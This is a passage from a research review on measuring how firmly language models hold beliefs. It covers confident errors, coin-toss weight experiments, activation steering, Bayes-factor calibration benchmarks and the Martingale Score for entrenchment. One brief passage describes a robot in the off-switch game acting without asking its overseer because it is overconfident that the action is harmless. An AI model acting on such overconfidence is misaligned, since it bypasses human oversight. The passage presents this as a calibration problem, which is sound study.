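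Even so, the forecasts were informative, since a randomly chosen problem that the model solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. Part of the overconfidence may come from the experiment's design, because a model that picks the problems it considers most promising will tend to pick those where it has overestimated its chances. Only one of the 87 forecasts was as high as 90%, so a monitor that looked only for extreme probabilities would have missed almost all of the overconfidence.

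### Confident errors

Averages can hide the cases that matter most here, in which a model is nearly certain of something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on trivia questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They put a harmless preamble before each question, such as one in which a child asks for help with a big school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. They measured the model's certainty in its wrong answer by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely token, and by how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly.

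Between 10 and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Training a model to follow instructions raised the probabilities it gave to wrong answers. In the base version of one model, Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5, and in the instruction-trained version about a fifth had at least 0.9. Confident errors also recurred across different preambles more often than chance would predict. With two different preambles, Llama's sets of confident errors on one collection of questions overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

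A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that 9 to 43% of the errors made despite knowledge were confident. It also checked that the model had the knowledge by steering its activations towards correct answers. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had seemed to know the answer to, but less than 8% of the errors on other questions.

These errors are a serious failure of calibration, but they are nearly the opposite of unrevisable beliefs, because removing a few sentences about a school project restores the right answer. A tester who saw only the child's version of the question would have recorded a firm false belief, even though the high probability depended on the prompt as well as the model.

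*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that are harder to correct. It calls a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is above the model's average confidence in right answers. The share of errors that count as delusions depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, delusions made up 21% of errors on trivia questions when confidence was measured by token probability, but 78% when it was measured by the confidence the model stated. The higher figure may be largely due to stated confidence varying so little. If a model gives "100%" for nearly every answer, most of its errors will be above its average for right answers.

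Delusions persisted more than ordinary errors in three kinds of test. Models withdrew delusions less often when the prompt encouraged admitting ignorance, gave them up less often after further training to answer "I don't know", and repeated them more often when asked to reconsider. None of these tests supplied evidence for a different answer, although Xu and colleagues describe delusions as persisting despite counterevidence. A request to reconsider carries little information, and a reasoner who is surer of an answer should change it less often in response.

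Most of the delusions disappeared when the researchers gave each model 20 relevant passages per question as evidence. Delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all answers for Llama, from 8.3% to 2.7% for Qwen, and from 14.6% to 4.1% for Mistral. Ordinary errors fell by similar proportions. The remaining third or so of the delusions could be stubborn beliefs, or the passages may not have helped with those questions.

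Xu and colleagues also trained models on facts about invented creatures to see where delusions come from. Wrong answers in the training data produced more delusions when they agreed with one another than when they differed. Delusions also appeared without any deliberate errors in the data. These delusions each had an average of 27 similar training questions with the same answer, which the model in effect treated as independent evidence. Removing such near-copies cut the delusion rate from 0.7% to 0.1%.

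Some of this misplaced confidence may come from specific parts of the network. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the calibration of three small models by switching off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Accuracy changed little. However, they counted any confidence of 50% or more as high, so their result provides little evidence about credences near 1.

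### Do models with extreme answers move less?

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured extreme answers and responses to new information in the same models. Each item had a photograph's caption, a statement about the scene, and a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The models estimated the probability of the statement without the new sentence and, in a separate conversation, with it. Answers of 5% or less, or 95% or more, counted as endpoint answers.

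| Model | Endpoint answers | Endpoint answers when averaging five estimates | Average movement in the right direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 |
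| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 |

Models that gave more endpoint answers did not move less. The two Gemini settings gave many and moved furthest, while gpt-oss-120b gave the fewest and moved least. However, this compares whole models and doesn't show how far individual endpoint answers moved. A model that jumps to 95% at every hint would also give many endpoint answers and move far.

The third column shows that some of the extremity comes from how the tester asks. When Jhang had the models list five estimates with weights and took the weighted average, endpoint answers became rarer in every model. But the small models' answers also moved less. OLMo-2's average movement dropped from 20 points to about 6, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped only from 25.3 to 22.8.

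Answers of 0% or 100% also limit what such a test can detect. If a model starts at 100%, its answer can't go any higher, so a supporting sentence will seem to have no effect even if it would have raised the log-odds considerably.

Jhang then presented the same sentences as hearsay, replacing "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". The models' probabilities moved less in 13 of 15 configurations, which is reasonable, because what someone said may be false. But for GPT-6.1 Sol, sentences that counted against a statement lost a third of their effect, while sentences in its favor lost only a tenth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini tended in the same direction, and OLMo-2 tended in the opposite one. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. It would matter for correcting models, because a user's objection usually reaches a model as something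 that someone said. We can't tell from the data whether any of the models moved too little, because nobody knows how far each sentence should have moved them.

### Checking an extreme claim

Suppose a model is right every time in n independent trials. If its true error rate is r, the chance of such a run is (1 − r)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, find the highest error rate that is still compatible with the run at 95% confidence by setting this chance to 5%:

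(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers use the same rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient has had.

A perfect score on 500 questions, the size of FermiEval's test set, would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%, which is not enough to confirm a claim of 99.8% certainty, since that allows an error rate of only 0.2%. To support a claim of one error in a million, a model would need about three million correct answers in a row, and a single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. Even a model with a true error rate of exactly one in a million would usually fail this test, because it would answer three million questions without a mistake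 only 5% of the time.

The questions would have to be independent, so a million rewordings of one question wouldn't be enough. The answer key would also have to be nearly perfect. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, three million questions would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and finding a few real errors among them would require checking them all. For a belief such as "this action is harmless", there may be no large set of comparable cases to test the system on.

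An extreme probability is much easier to refute than a moderate one. If a model gives 100 answers and assigns each a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong should be about one in 10,000, so a single mistake is strong evidence that the model is overconfident.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

There is also a reason to distrust most extreme credences without running any trials. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a poor model or a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability of an event is therefore:

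P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed. If the disaster would then have a chance of one in a hundred, the possibility of a flaw contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk. That is 10,000 times the original figure, and refining the calculation can't reduce it. Reducing it would take better grounds for trusting the argument, or for thinking the disaster unlikely even if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates.

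The same correction could make the robot in the off-switch game ask before acting. The robot put the chance that its action was harmful at one in a million, and it went ahead without asking because asking was worthwhile only above one in a thousand. If it allowed for a 1% chance that its reasoning was flawed, and a 20% chance of harm in that case, its credence in harm would be at least one in 500, so it would ask.

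The limit this argument sets varies from one credence to another. Someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets can reasonably put the chance of winning at about one in ten million. They may be wrong about how the draw works, but that gives them no particular reason to expect their own ticket to win, so the second term stays tiny. The limit matters when the event would be quite possible if the reasoning were flawed, as harm would be for most judgments that an action is safe.

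The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of the chance that the reasoning is flawed. A system with complete confidence in its reasoning will set that chance to zero, so the correction won't change its answer. The system's record on comparable questions is a better basis for the estimate.

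## How can one measure how much evidence would change a belief?

A tester can give a model evidence in known amounts, measure its belief after each amount, and work out how much more evidence would change its answer. Simpler tests only check whether the answer changed. For example, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says or does after reading more text. This measures the size of the change but not the strength of the evidence that caused it.

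Researchers have controlled the evidence by using coin tosses, results from biology experiments, and sample answers for a model to imitate. Coin tosses are the easiest to interpret because probability theory gives the right answer.

### Content and weight

Suppose someone tosses a coin with an unknown chance of heads, and at the start every possible chance is equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is:

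p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5 for the probability of heads. One more head raises the estimate to 0.60 after two tosses, but only to 0.51 after 40.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief's content as the prediction it makes now, and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. In the example, both beliefs have a content of 0.5, but one has a weight of 2 and the other 40. (This weight is different from the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a Bayes factor.) A belief with a content of 0.5 and 10,000 tosses behind it would be very hard to move, but its content alone would not show this.

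To measure weight, a tester shows the model some old tosses, of which a share π are heads, and then m new tosses, of which a share κ are heads. The tester repeats this with different shares and fits a straight-line formula to the model's answers:

estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a measures how much of the old evidence still shows in the answer, S measures how strongly the answer responds to the new evidence, and c is a constant. The weight is then:

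w = m × a / S

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82. (The extra 2 in 82 comes from the starting assumption about the coin.) The weight w is therefore 16 × 64/16, or 64, the number of old tosses. Using a ratio also removes a common distortion, in which a model squeezes all its answers towards 50%, because this shrinks a and S by the same factor and leaves w unchanged.

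### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues measured weights in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read either a record of 64 coin tosses, written out as a string of Hs and Ts, or a summary that gave only the counts. It then read sixteen new tosses on a separate line and estimated either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal reasoner would treat the record and the summary as the same evidence and base both answers on the same number.

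Across the nine models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The correct value in every cell of the table below is 64.

| Model | Record, 100-toss question | Summary, 100-toss question | Record, next-toss question | Summary, next-toss question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
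| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no more accurate. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. When the question was about the next toss, the largest models treated the two forms alike, but they gave both only a third to a half of the correct weight.

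A simpler method, which needs no fitted formula, is to compare how far estimates move after the same new evidence. Li and colleagues chose cases where a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record as after a summary, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B moved by the same, correct amount in both cases, but it lost this consistency when the question changed, as the table shows.

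Even a line break changed the model's sensitivity S, measured here from the probability it gave to H as the next letter. An ideal reasoner's S would be about 0.20. Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.36, nearly double that, when the new tosses began on their own line, and zero when the same tosses continued the old line.

Li and colleagues think these models carry forward an answer but no running count of the evidence behind it. In their view, each time someone questions the answer, the model recovers the weight from whatever text it can look back at. They tested this in Llama by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything that came after the record. The hidden tosses' influence on the answer fell to 34% of its former level and the weight to 29%, even though the model could see those tosses when it processed the last 16.

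Reasoning in writing nearly removed the problem. When three models answered directly, they gave 64 tosses weights between 16 and 107. After a reasoning step, they gave them weights between 58 and 67, whichever form the evidence took. The models almost always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion. They relied on the written count even when it was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

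Some commercial models also came close to 64. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both the record and the summary weights of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. The failures in the open models are therefore not inherent to language models. A tester who finds a belief with an enormous weight should first let the model write out its reasoning, because it may only have failed to count the new evidence.

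### A belief that no new toss moved

In another version of the test, the model first read a source's estimate of the probability of heads, say 75%, instead of a series of tosses. It was also told that earlier checks had found this source accurate 95% of the time. The model then read the sixteen new tosses.

An ideal reasoner would trust such a source at first and abandon it once the tosses contradicted it. Suppose only four of the sixteen tosses are heads. If the chance of heads were 75%, that result would be about 1,700 times less probable than if the source knew nothing and every possible chance of heads were equally likely. That is 32 decibans of evidence against the source, while its record of accuracy counts for only 13 in its favor. The probability that the source is right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the estimated chance of heads on the next toss falls from 74% to 28%.

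When asked for the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not change its answer at all in response to new tosses. This was true even when the rate it had been given came from a source described as accurate only 55% of the time. Its estimated sensitivity to new tosses was so close to zero that the belief's weight had to be above 13,000 observations. On its own, this result looks like an effectively unrevisable belief.

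But when Li and colleagues asked the same model for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 observations, even though the two questions have the same correct answer. The other five models in this part of the study revised the rate under both questions, but gave it 3 to 29 times less weight when asked about the next toss. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave it only as much weight as about one or two observations.

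For an unrevisable belief, this method would give a sensitivity (S) near zero and a weight (w) too large to estimate. Li and colleagues record a belief as "not revised" if the uncertainty range for S includes zero or if w is above 1,000. That result sets a lower limit on the weight for only one question and one kind of evidence, so it can't show that no evidence would change the belief.

A model may also keep its estimate unchanged because the prompt told it to. In some tests, the prompt instructed the model to treat the probability of heads as a given number, and the strictest version said to do so regardless of any observations. None of the models revised that number when asked the 100-toss question. They were following the instruction, so their answers reveal little about what they believe about the coin. A tester therefore has to check that the prompt contains nothing the model could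 take as an instruction to keep its estimate fixed.

### Beliefs set by steering

Unlike evidence in a prompt, activation steering can change a model's answer without leaving any text for the model to attend to later. It adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. Li and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations after records of coin tosses with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads. When they added this difference once, at the end of a record of sixteen tosses, the model predicted the next toss much as if it had read a different record.

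In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid most of the change. Llama retained at most 12% of it, compared with 42% for a belief based on a real record. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 24% and 43%. A description of a town library of the same length left the steered belief in place, so the added text alone did not cause the reversal. The models also responded normally to the new tosses, so the steered belief itself had little resistance to new evidence.

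Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, retained 34 to 61% of the steered change after sixteen tosses, more than the 29% it retained from a real record. Three quarters of its layers carry forward a running internal state instead of attending to earlier text, which may be why the change lasted. But the model is also newer and larger, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Li and colleagues tested whether steering could make a belief firmer without changing what it predicts. They steered with the difference between activations after long and short records. In Llama, a record of 64 tosses had a measured weight of about 17, but adding this difference to the activations for a record of eight left its weight between 3 and 5. Copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one also failed to transfer the long record's weight.

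Steering that stays on throughout the conversation acts more like a changed prior, which new evidence can outweigh but not remove. In Qwen3-8B, continuous steering also cut the sensitivity to sixteen new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10. A developer who steers a model towards a belief therefore has to test it with contrary evidence, because the model's immediate answer does not show whether the belief will withstand that evidence.

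### Bayes factors from stated probabilities

Outside simple cases like coin tossing, nobody usually knows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For example, if a drug suppresses a gene in lung cancer cells, it is hard to say how much more likely that makes it to do the same in colon cancer cells. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking a model's updates against results the model has not seen.

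The EDB-Bio benchmark contains about 96,000 hypotheses from three kinds of biology data: the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each hypothesis comes with up to sixteen results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model gives a probability for the hypothesis before seeing any of these results and again after each one. The experiment that tests the hypothesis directly is hidden from the model and determines the correct answer.

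Two successive probabilities give the Bayes factor that the model in effect assigned to the result between them:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

If a model's confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 50% after it sees a piece of evidence, its odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. Dividing the new odds by the old shows that the model treated the evidence as having a Bayes factor of 4, or about 6 decibans. This division cancels out the starting belief, so a tester can compare models that began with very different opinions.

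To test whether a model's updates are the right size, Igoe and colleagues sort them into five groups, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Among cases with similar starting beliefs, they calculate the odds that the hypothesis was true for each group and divide them by the odds after updates near zero. If the updates are the right size, the hypotheses the model raised by 6 decibans should have odds about 6 decibans higher than those it left alone. The slope of the line relating the true change to the model's change is β.

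A β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. The model overreacts if β is below 1 and underreacts if it is above 1. With a β of 0.13, for example, a model that updated by 10 decibans, from 50% to 91%, should have updated by only 1.3 decibans, to about 57%.

Every model had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without a reasoning step. The general-purpose frontier models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also overreacted. The highest β was 0.89, for a version of the same Qwen model that Igoe and colleagues had trained on such hypotheses, with a reward for accurate probabilities. Training can therefore change the size of a model's updates.

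Some of the apparent overreaction is noise. A model that samples its answers may give a probability of 30% one time and 40% the next from the same evidence, and β counts this difference as an update that wasn't borne out. But a version of the trained model that gives the same probability every time had a β of only 0.41, so noise can't explain all of the overreaction.

### Overreaction alongside low forecasts

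The same models that overreacted to single results also gave hypotheses too low a probability overall. Half the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, but the frontier models' average forecasts were well below 50%. Although these models ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 74 to 75% of the time, their probabilities scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

These findings are compatible because a forecaster can start too low, jump too far up after one result and too far down after the next, and still be too low at the end. We therefore can't tell from a model's overreaction to individual items how far a long series will move it. After sixteen results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the right answer by only 1.4 decibans on average, a factor of about 1.4 in the odds. The untrained Qwen model without reasoning had moved furthest, by 4.4 decibans, but it also had the worst overall score.

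Small total movement isn't evidence of stubbornness here, since most of the results were inconclusive. In the drug data, 88% of them were.

The benchmark's design may also have made the forecasts look worse than they were. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, but only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect, so a model that knows the field might reasonably start with a low probability. Claude's calibration error was about 33 percentage points on the drug data and 31 on the data about genes that cancer cells need, where true cases are also rare. It was 8 points on genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mostly of positive findings. Telling models to assume a starting probability of 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made them worse at ranking hypotheses.

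### What β would miss

A belief that never moves would not show up in β, because Igoe and colleagues leave out every update of exactly zero. They do this because models that state probabilities in words often repeat the same number. Zero updates made up 68% of all updates for their best-calibrated model. They also clip probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a fall from 99.9999% to 99.9%, which takes 30 decibans of evidence, would count as no change.

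A model that updated its beliefs, but by too little, would have a β above 1. If β were 5, each update would be a fifth of the proper size. But β is an average over updates on hundreds of hypotheses, so one stuck belief would hardly affect it. A tester could look for such a belief with the same probabilities by following one claim at a time, keeping the zeros, and asking for answers precise enough to distinguish 99.9% from 99.9999%. If the belief were stuck, the model's Bayes factors for clear evidence on that claim would all be close to 1, while those for similar evidence on other claims would be larger.

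Dividing a belief's distance from even odds by the size of a typical update gives the number of items of evidence needed to reach even odds, but only if the model's updates add up. For example, a belief 40 decibans from even odds would need twenty items that each move it by 2. Igoe and colleagues found that updates often don't add up. They gave models a supporting result, a matching result with the opposite effect, and then both together. The combined update differed from the sum of the separate ones by 0.3 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6 for Claude Opus 5, but by 7.5 for the untrained Qwen model without reasoning. The order of the evidence also mattered, although for most models the effect was well under one deciban.

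β also requires someone to know which hypotheses were true. The Martingale Score avoids this by checking whether a model's updates are predictable from what it already believes.

### How many examples flip a belief

Bigelow and colleagues offer a way to predict how much evidence a belief will take when each item counts for less than the one before, as the sample exchanges did in their experiments. Earlier work had found that a model's errors in predicting the next example shrink as a power of the number it has already seen. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example add an amount proportional to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Adding these amounts up gives a total that grows roughly as N^(1−α), so the log-odds after N examples are:

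log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The belief flips when the log-odds reach zero, which happens when γ × N^(1−α) equals −b. Solving for N gives the number of examples needed:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent greatly affects how many examples are needed to flip a belief. The table gives that number for three values of α, assuming γ is 5 decibans, so that the first example is worth 5 decibans.

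| Starting credence | b (decibans) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −10 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1% | −20 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.01% | −40 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 0.0001% | −60 | 12 | 144 | 20,736 |

With α = 0, every example counts equally and even a one-in-a-million belief flips after twelve examples, but with α = 0.75 the same belief needs more than 20,000. So a belief can become effectively unrevisable without an extreme prior if repeated evidence loses value quickly and nobody can supply enough of it. If the value of successive examples fell faster than 1/n, their total value would approach a ceiling, and no number of examples could flip a sufficiently low prior.

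In this formula, steering adds a constant to b. For a starting credence of 1% and an α of 0.5, steering worth 10 decibans in the new direction would reduce the number of examples needed from 16 to 4, and the same amount in the other direction would raise it to 36. But when Bigelow and colleagues made the steering very strong, the models' answers drifted towards 50% whatever the examples showed, so a tester can't keep increasing the steering to simulate firmer beliefs.

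The formula fits well when the model's behavior shifts measurably. In one harmless test, the model had to learn swapped labels for the tone of financial news sentences, so that "positive", for example, no longer had its usual meaning. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's actual behavior. For traits that models are already fairly willing to express, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation was 0.87. Across the main experiments with three small models, predicted and observed flip points had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

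An unrevisable belief would have a flip point beyond the number of independent examples that anyone could provide. But its curve would also be nearly flat over the range tested, which would fit many combinations of b, γ and α. One combination might imply a flip at 500 examples and another at 50 million. The main experiments stopped at 128 examples, so a prediction in the thousands would depend entirely on the formula still holding at that scale. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities helps, because it makes early progress visible.

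### From coins to beliefs learned in training

None of these studies measures how firmly a model holds what it learned in training. The coin experiments set beliefs through a prompt or activations, and Li and colleagues did not test beliefs set by further training or editing the weights. The swapped labels and adopted traits in the work of Bigelow and colleagues are more like conventions for a conversation than facts about the world. EDB-Bio comes closer, because the model's initial probability for each hypothesis can only come from training, but it measures average updates and was not designed to find beliefs that resist evidence.

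If Li and colleagues are right that models recover the weight of a belief by looking back at the text behind it, it is unclear how they would do this for trained beliefs, because they can no longer look at the training documents. The steered beliefs in the two 8-billion-parameter models also had no text behind them, and the models gave them up at once. By analogy, trained beliefs would be weak too.

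Li and colleagues, however, also gave models the coin problem with no earlier tosses, record or stated rate, so any resistance to the new tosses had to come from the model itself. When Llama-3.1-8B estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, its starting assumption was worth 887 observations, compared with 2 for the ideal reasoner. At that weight, seeing twelve heads instead of four in sixteen new tosses changes the estimate by less than one percentage point.

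That might reflect a firm belief, learned in training, that coins are fair, or a habit of answering "50" to questions of this form. The habit looks more likely, because the same assumption was equivalent to only 14 observations when the researchers measured it from the probability that Llama gave to H as the next letter. In Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, it was equivalent to 7 or 8 observations on the 100-toss question. Neither the steered beliefs nor this starting assumption is a good enough model of a trained belief to settle which way the analogy should run.

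The method itself should transfer if there is a natural unit of evidence. Li and colleagues suggest training two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble observations and the other directly on the target probability. A tester would then give both copies the same contradicting evidence and compare how fast they revise. A claim about a single event has no repeated tosses to count, so the tester would have to measure evidence in decibans and justify an estimate of how many each document or measurement provides.

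## Can entrenchment be detected without knowing what the evidence is worth?

Testers can measure how much evidence it would take to change a belief if they have evidence of known strength or an answer key, but for most beliefs they have neither. Many moral and political questions, for example, will never have an answer key.

Testers can still look for signs of entrenchment. If they can predict how a model will change its mind from its starting opinion, something other than evidence is probably driving the changes. They can also check whether a belief is consistent with what else the model accepts, or whether the model revises its beliefs as logic requires.

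### The Martingale Score

Someone who expects to become more confident in a claim should already be more confident in it. Suppose a Bayesian has 80% credence in a claim and is about to see a test result that will move this to either 90% or 50%. For 80% to be the right credence now, the probability of a rise must be 75% and that of a fall 25%, because 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. The rise is three times as likely as the fall but a third of the size, so the average change is zero. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

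He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The score is the slope M, which is zero if changes average zero at every starting point and positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall.

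For example, suppose a model's beliefs on three questions start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and end at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the starting beliefs lie −0.3, 0 and +0.3 from their average. The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared distances:

M = (0.03 + 0 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.33

Each belief that started away from the middle has moved a third further out.

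### Entrenchment during reasoning

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. They also decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. In some runs the model got no special instructions. In others it was told either to consider that it might be wrong or to argue only for what it already believed.

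With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. The published average for paper reviews is 0.086, but this appears to treat negative scores as positive. With the signs kept, the average is about 0.057. The scores are per reasoning step. If a score of 0.1 held at every step, a belief slightly above the middle would be nearly twice as far from the middle after seven steps.

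Debate lowered the average score for forecasts and opinions but not for paper reviews, where all 18 debate scores were positive and averaged about 0.14. Instructions made little difference to the overall average, which was 0.082 when models were told to argue for their existing belief, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.072 when they were told to be self-critical. All three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, although that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

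He and colleagues also compared the size of Martingale Scores with forecasting accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. They did not demonstrate this link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. They compared combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method, so the results can't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

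In this study, a judge, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief as a probability after each step. Other judges, including two people who rated about 20 problems each, agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. But the judge was told to give its own probability as an outside observer, so the score partly measures how persuasive the reasoning was. A model that had already settled on an answer and argued for it over several paragraphs would get a positive score without changing its belief.

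### What a score of zero can hide

The Martingale Score measures bias in how beliefs change, and a belief that never changes has no such bias. The table shows four systems that each start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| System | Beliefs afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards its existing leaning | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | +0.33 |
| Moves back towards the middle | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.33 |
| Never moves | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 |
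| Drifts towards "yes" on every question | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 |

A system that never updates therefore gets the same score as a perfect Bayesian. So does one that makes every update a tenth of the proper size, since a tenth of an average of zero is still zero. This means the score can't be used to measure a belief's weight. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to models that read only their own earlier answers, where it is a sign of stability, but a frozen belief satisfies it there too.

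The score also shares two weaknesses with β. It is barely sensitive to changes in very confident beliefs, and averaging over many beliefs can hide one that is stuck. Switching to log-odds would not solve the first problem, because a Bayesian's average change is zero only when measured in probabilities.

Positive scores can also be false alarms. The martingale property describes what a reasoner should expect given its own beliefs, which matches the average over real questions only if those beliefs are well calibrated at the start. Suppose a cautious model gives 60% to claims that are true 90% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 10% of the time. If someone tells it the answers, its average belief rises to 90% in the first group and falls to 10% in the second. The score is 3, even though the model has updated correctly.

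Distrust can have a similar effect. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses people who don't fully trust a source that is in fact sound. Evidence against a firmly held view makes them doubt the source, so they discount the evidence and their view hardens. A tester can't tell from a positive score alone whether a model is clinging to a conclusion or doubts the source of the evidence.

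### Overreaction when data arrive

He and colleagues mostly studied models reasoning on their own, and left the search for new evidence to future work. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a stream of new results in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, and found the opposite bias. Five frontier models chose batches of experiments, such as which chemical reactions to try, and saw the results before choosing again. A judge read their reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. The Martingale Score was negative at every step, whether the prompt gave the full chemical names, disguised them or removed the chemistry. Beliefs moved most after the first results.

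This fits the overreaction that Igoe and colleagues found on biology hypotheses. But overconfident starting beliefs would also produce a negative score, because good evidence should on average move them towards the middle.

Akke and colleagues also corrected an error that noise introduces into the score. If a judge happens to read the starting belief as too high, the measured change will be too low by the same amount, so random misreadings alone make the slope negative. Suppose a system never changes its mind, its true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is then:

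M = −0.1² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.2

Without the correction, a completely immovable system would appear to overreact. In the study by He and colleagues, independent errors of this kind would have made entrenchment look smaller than it was.

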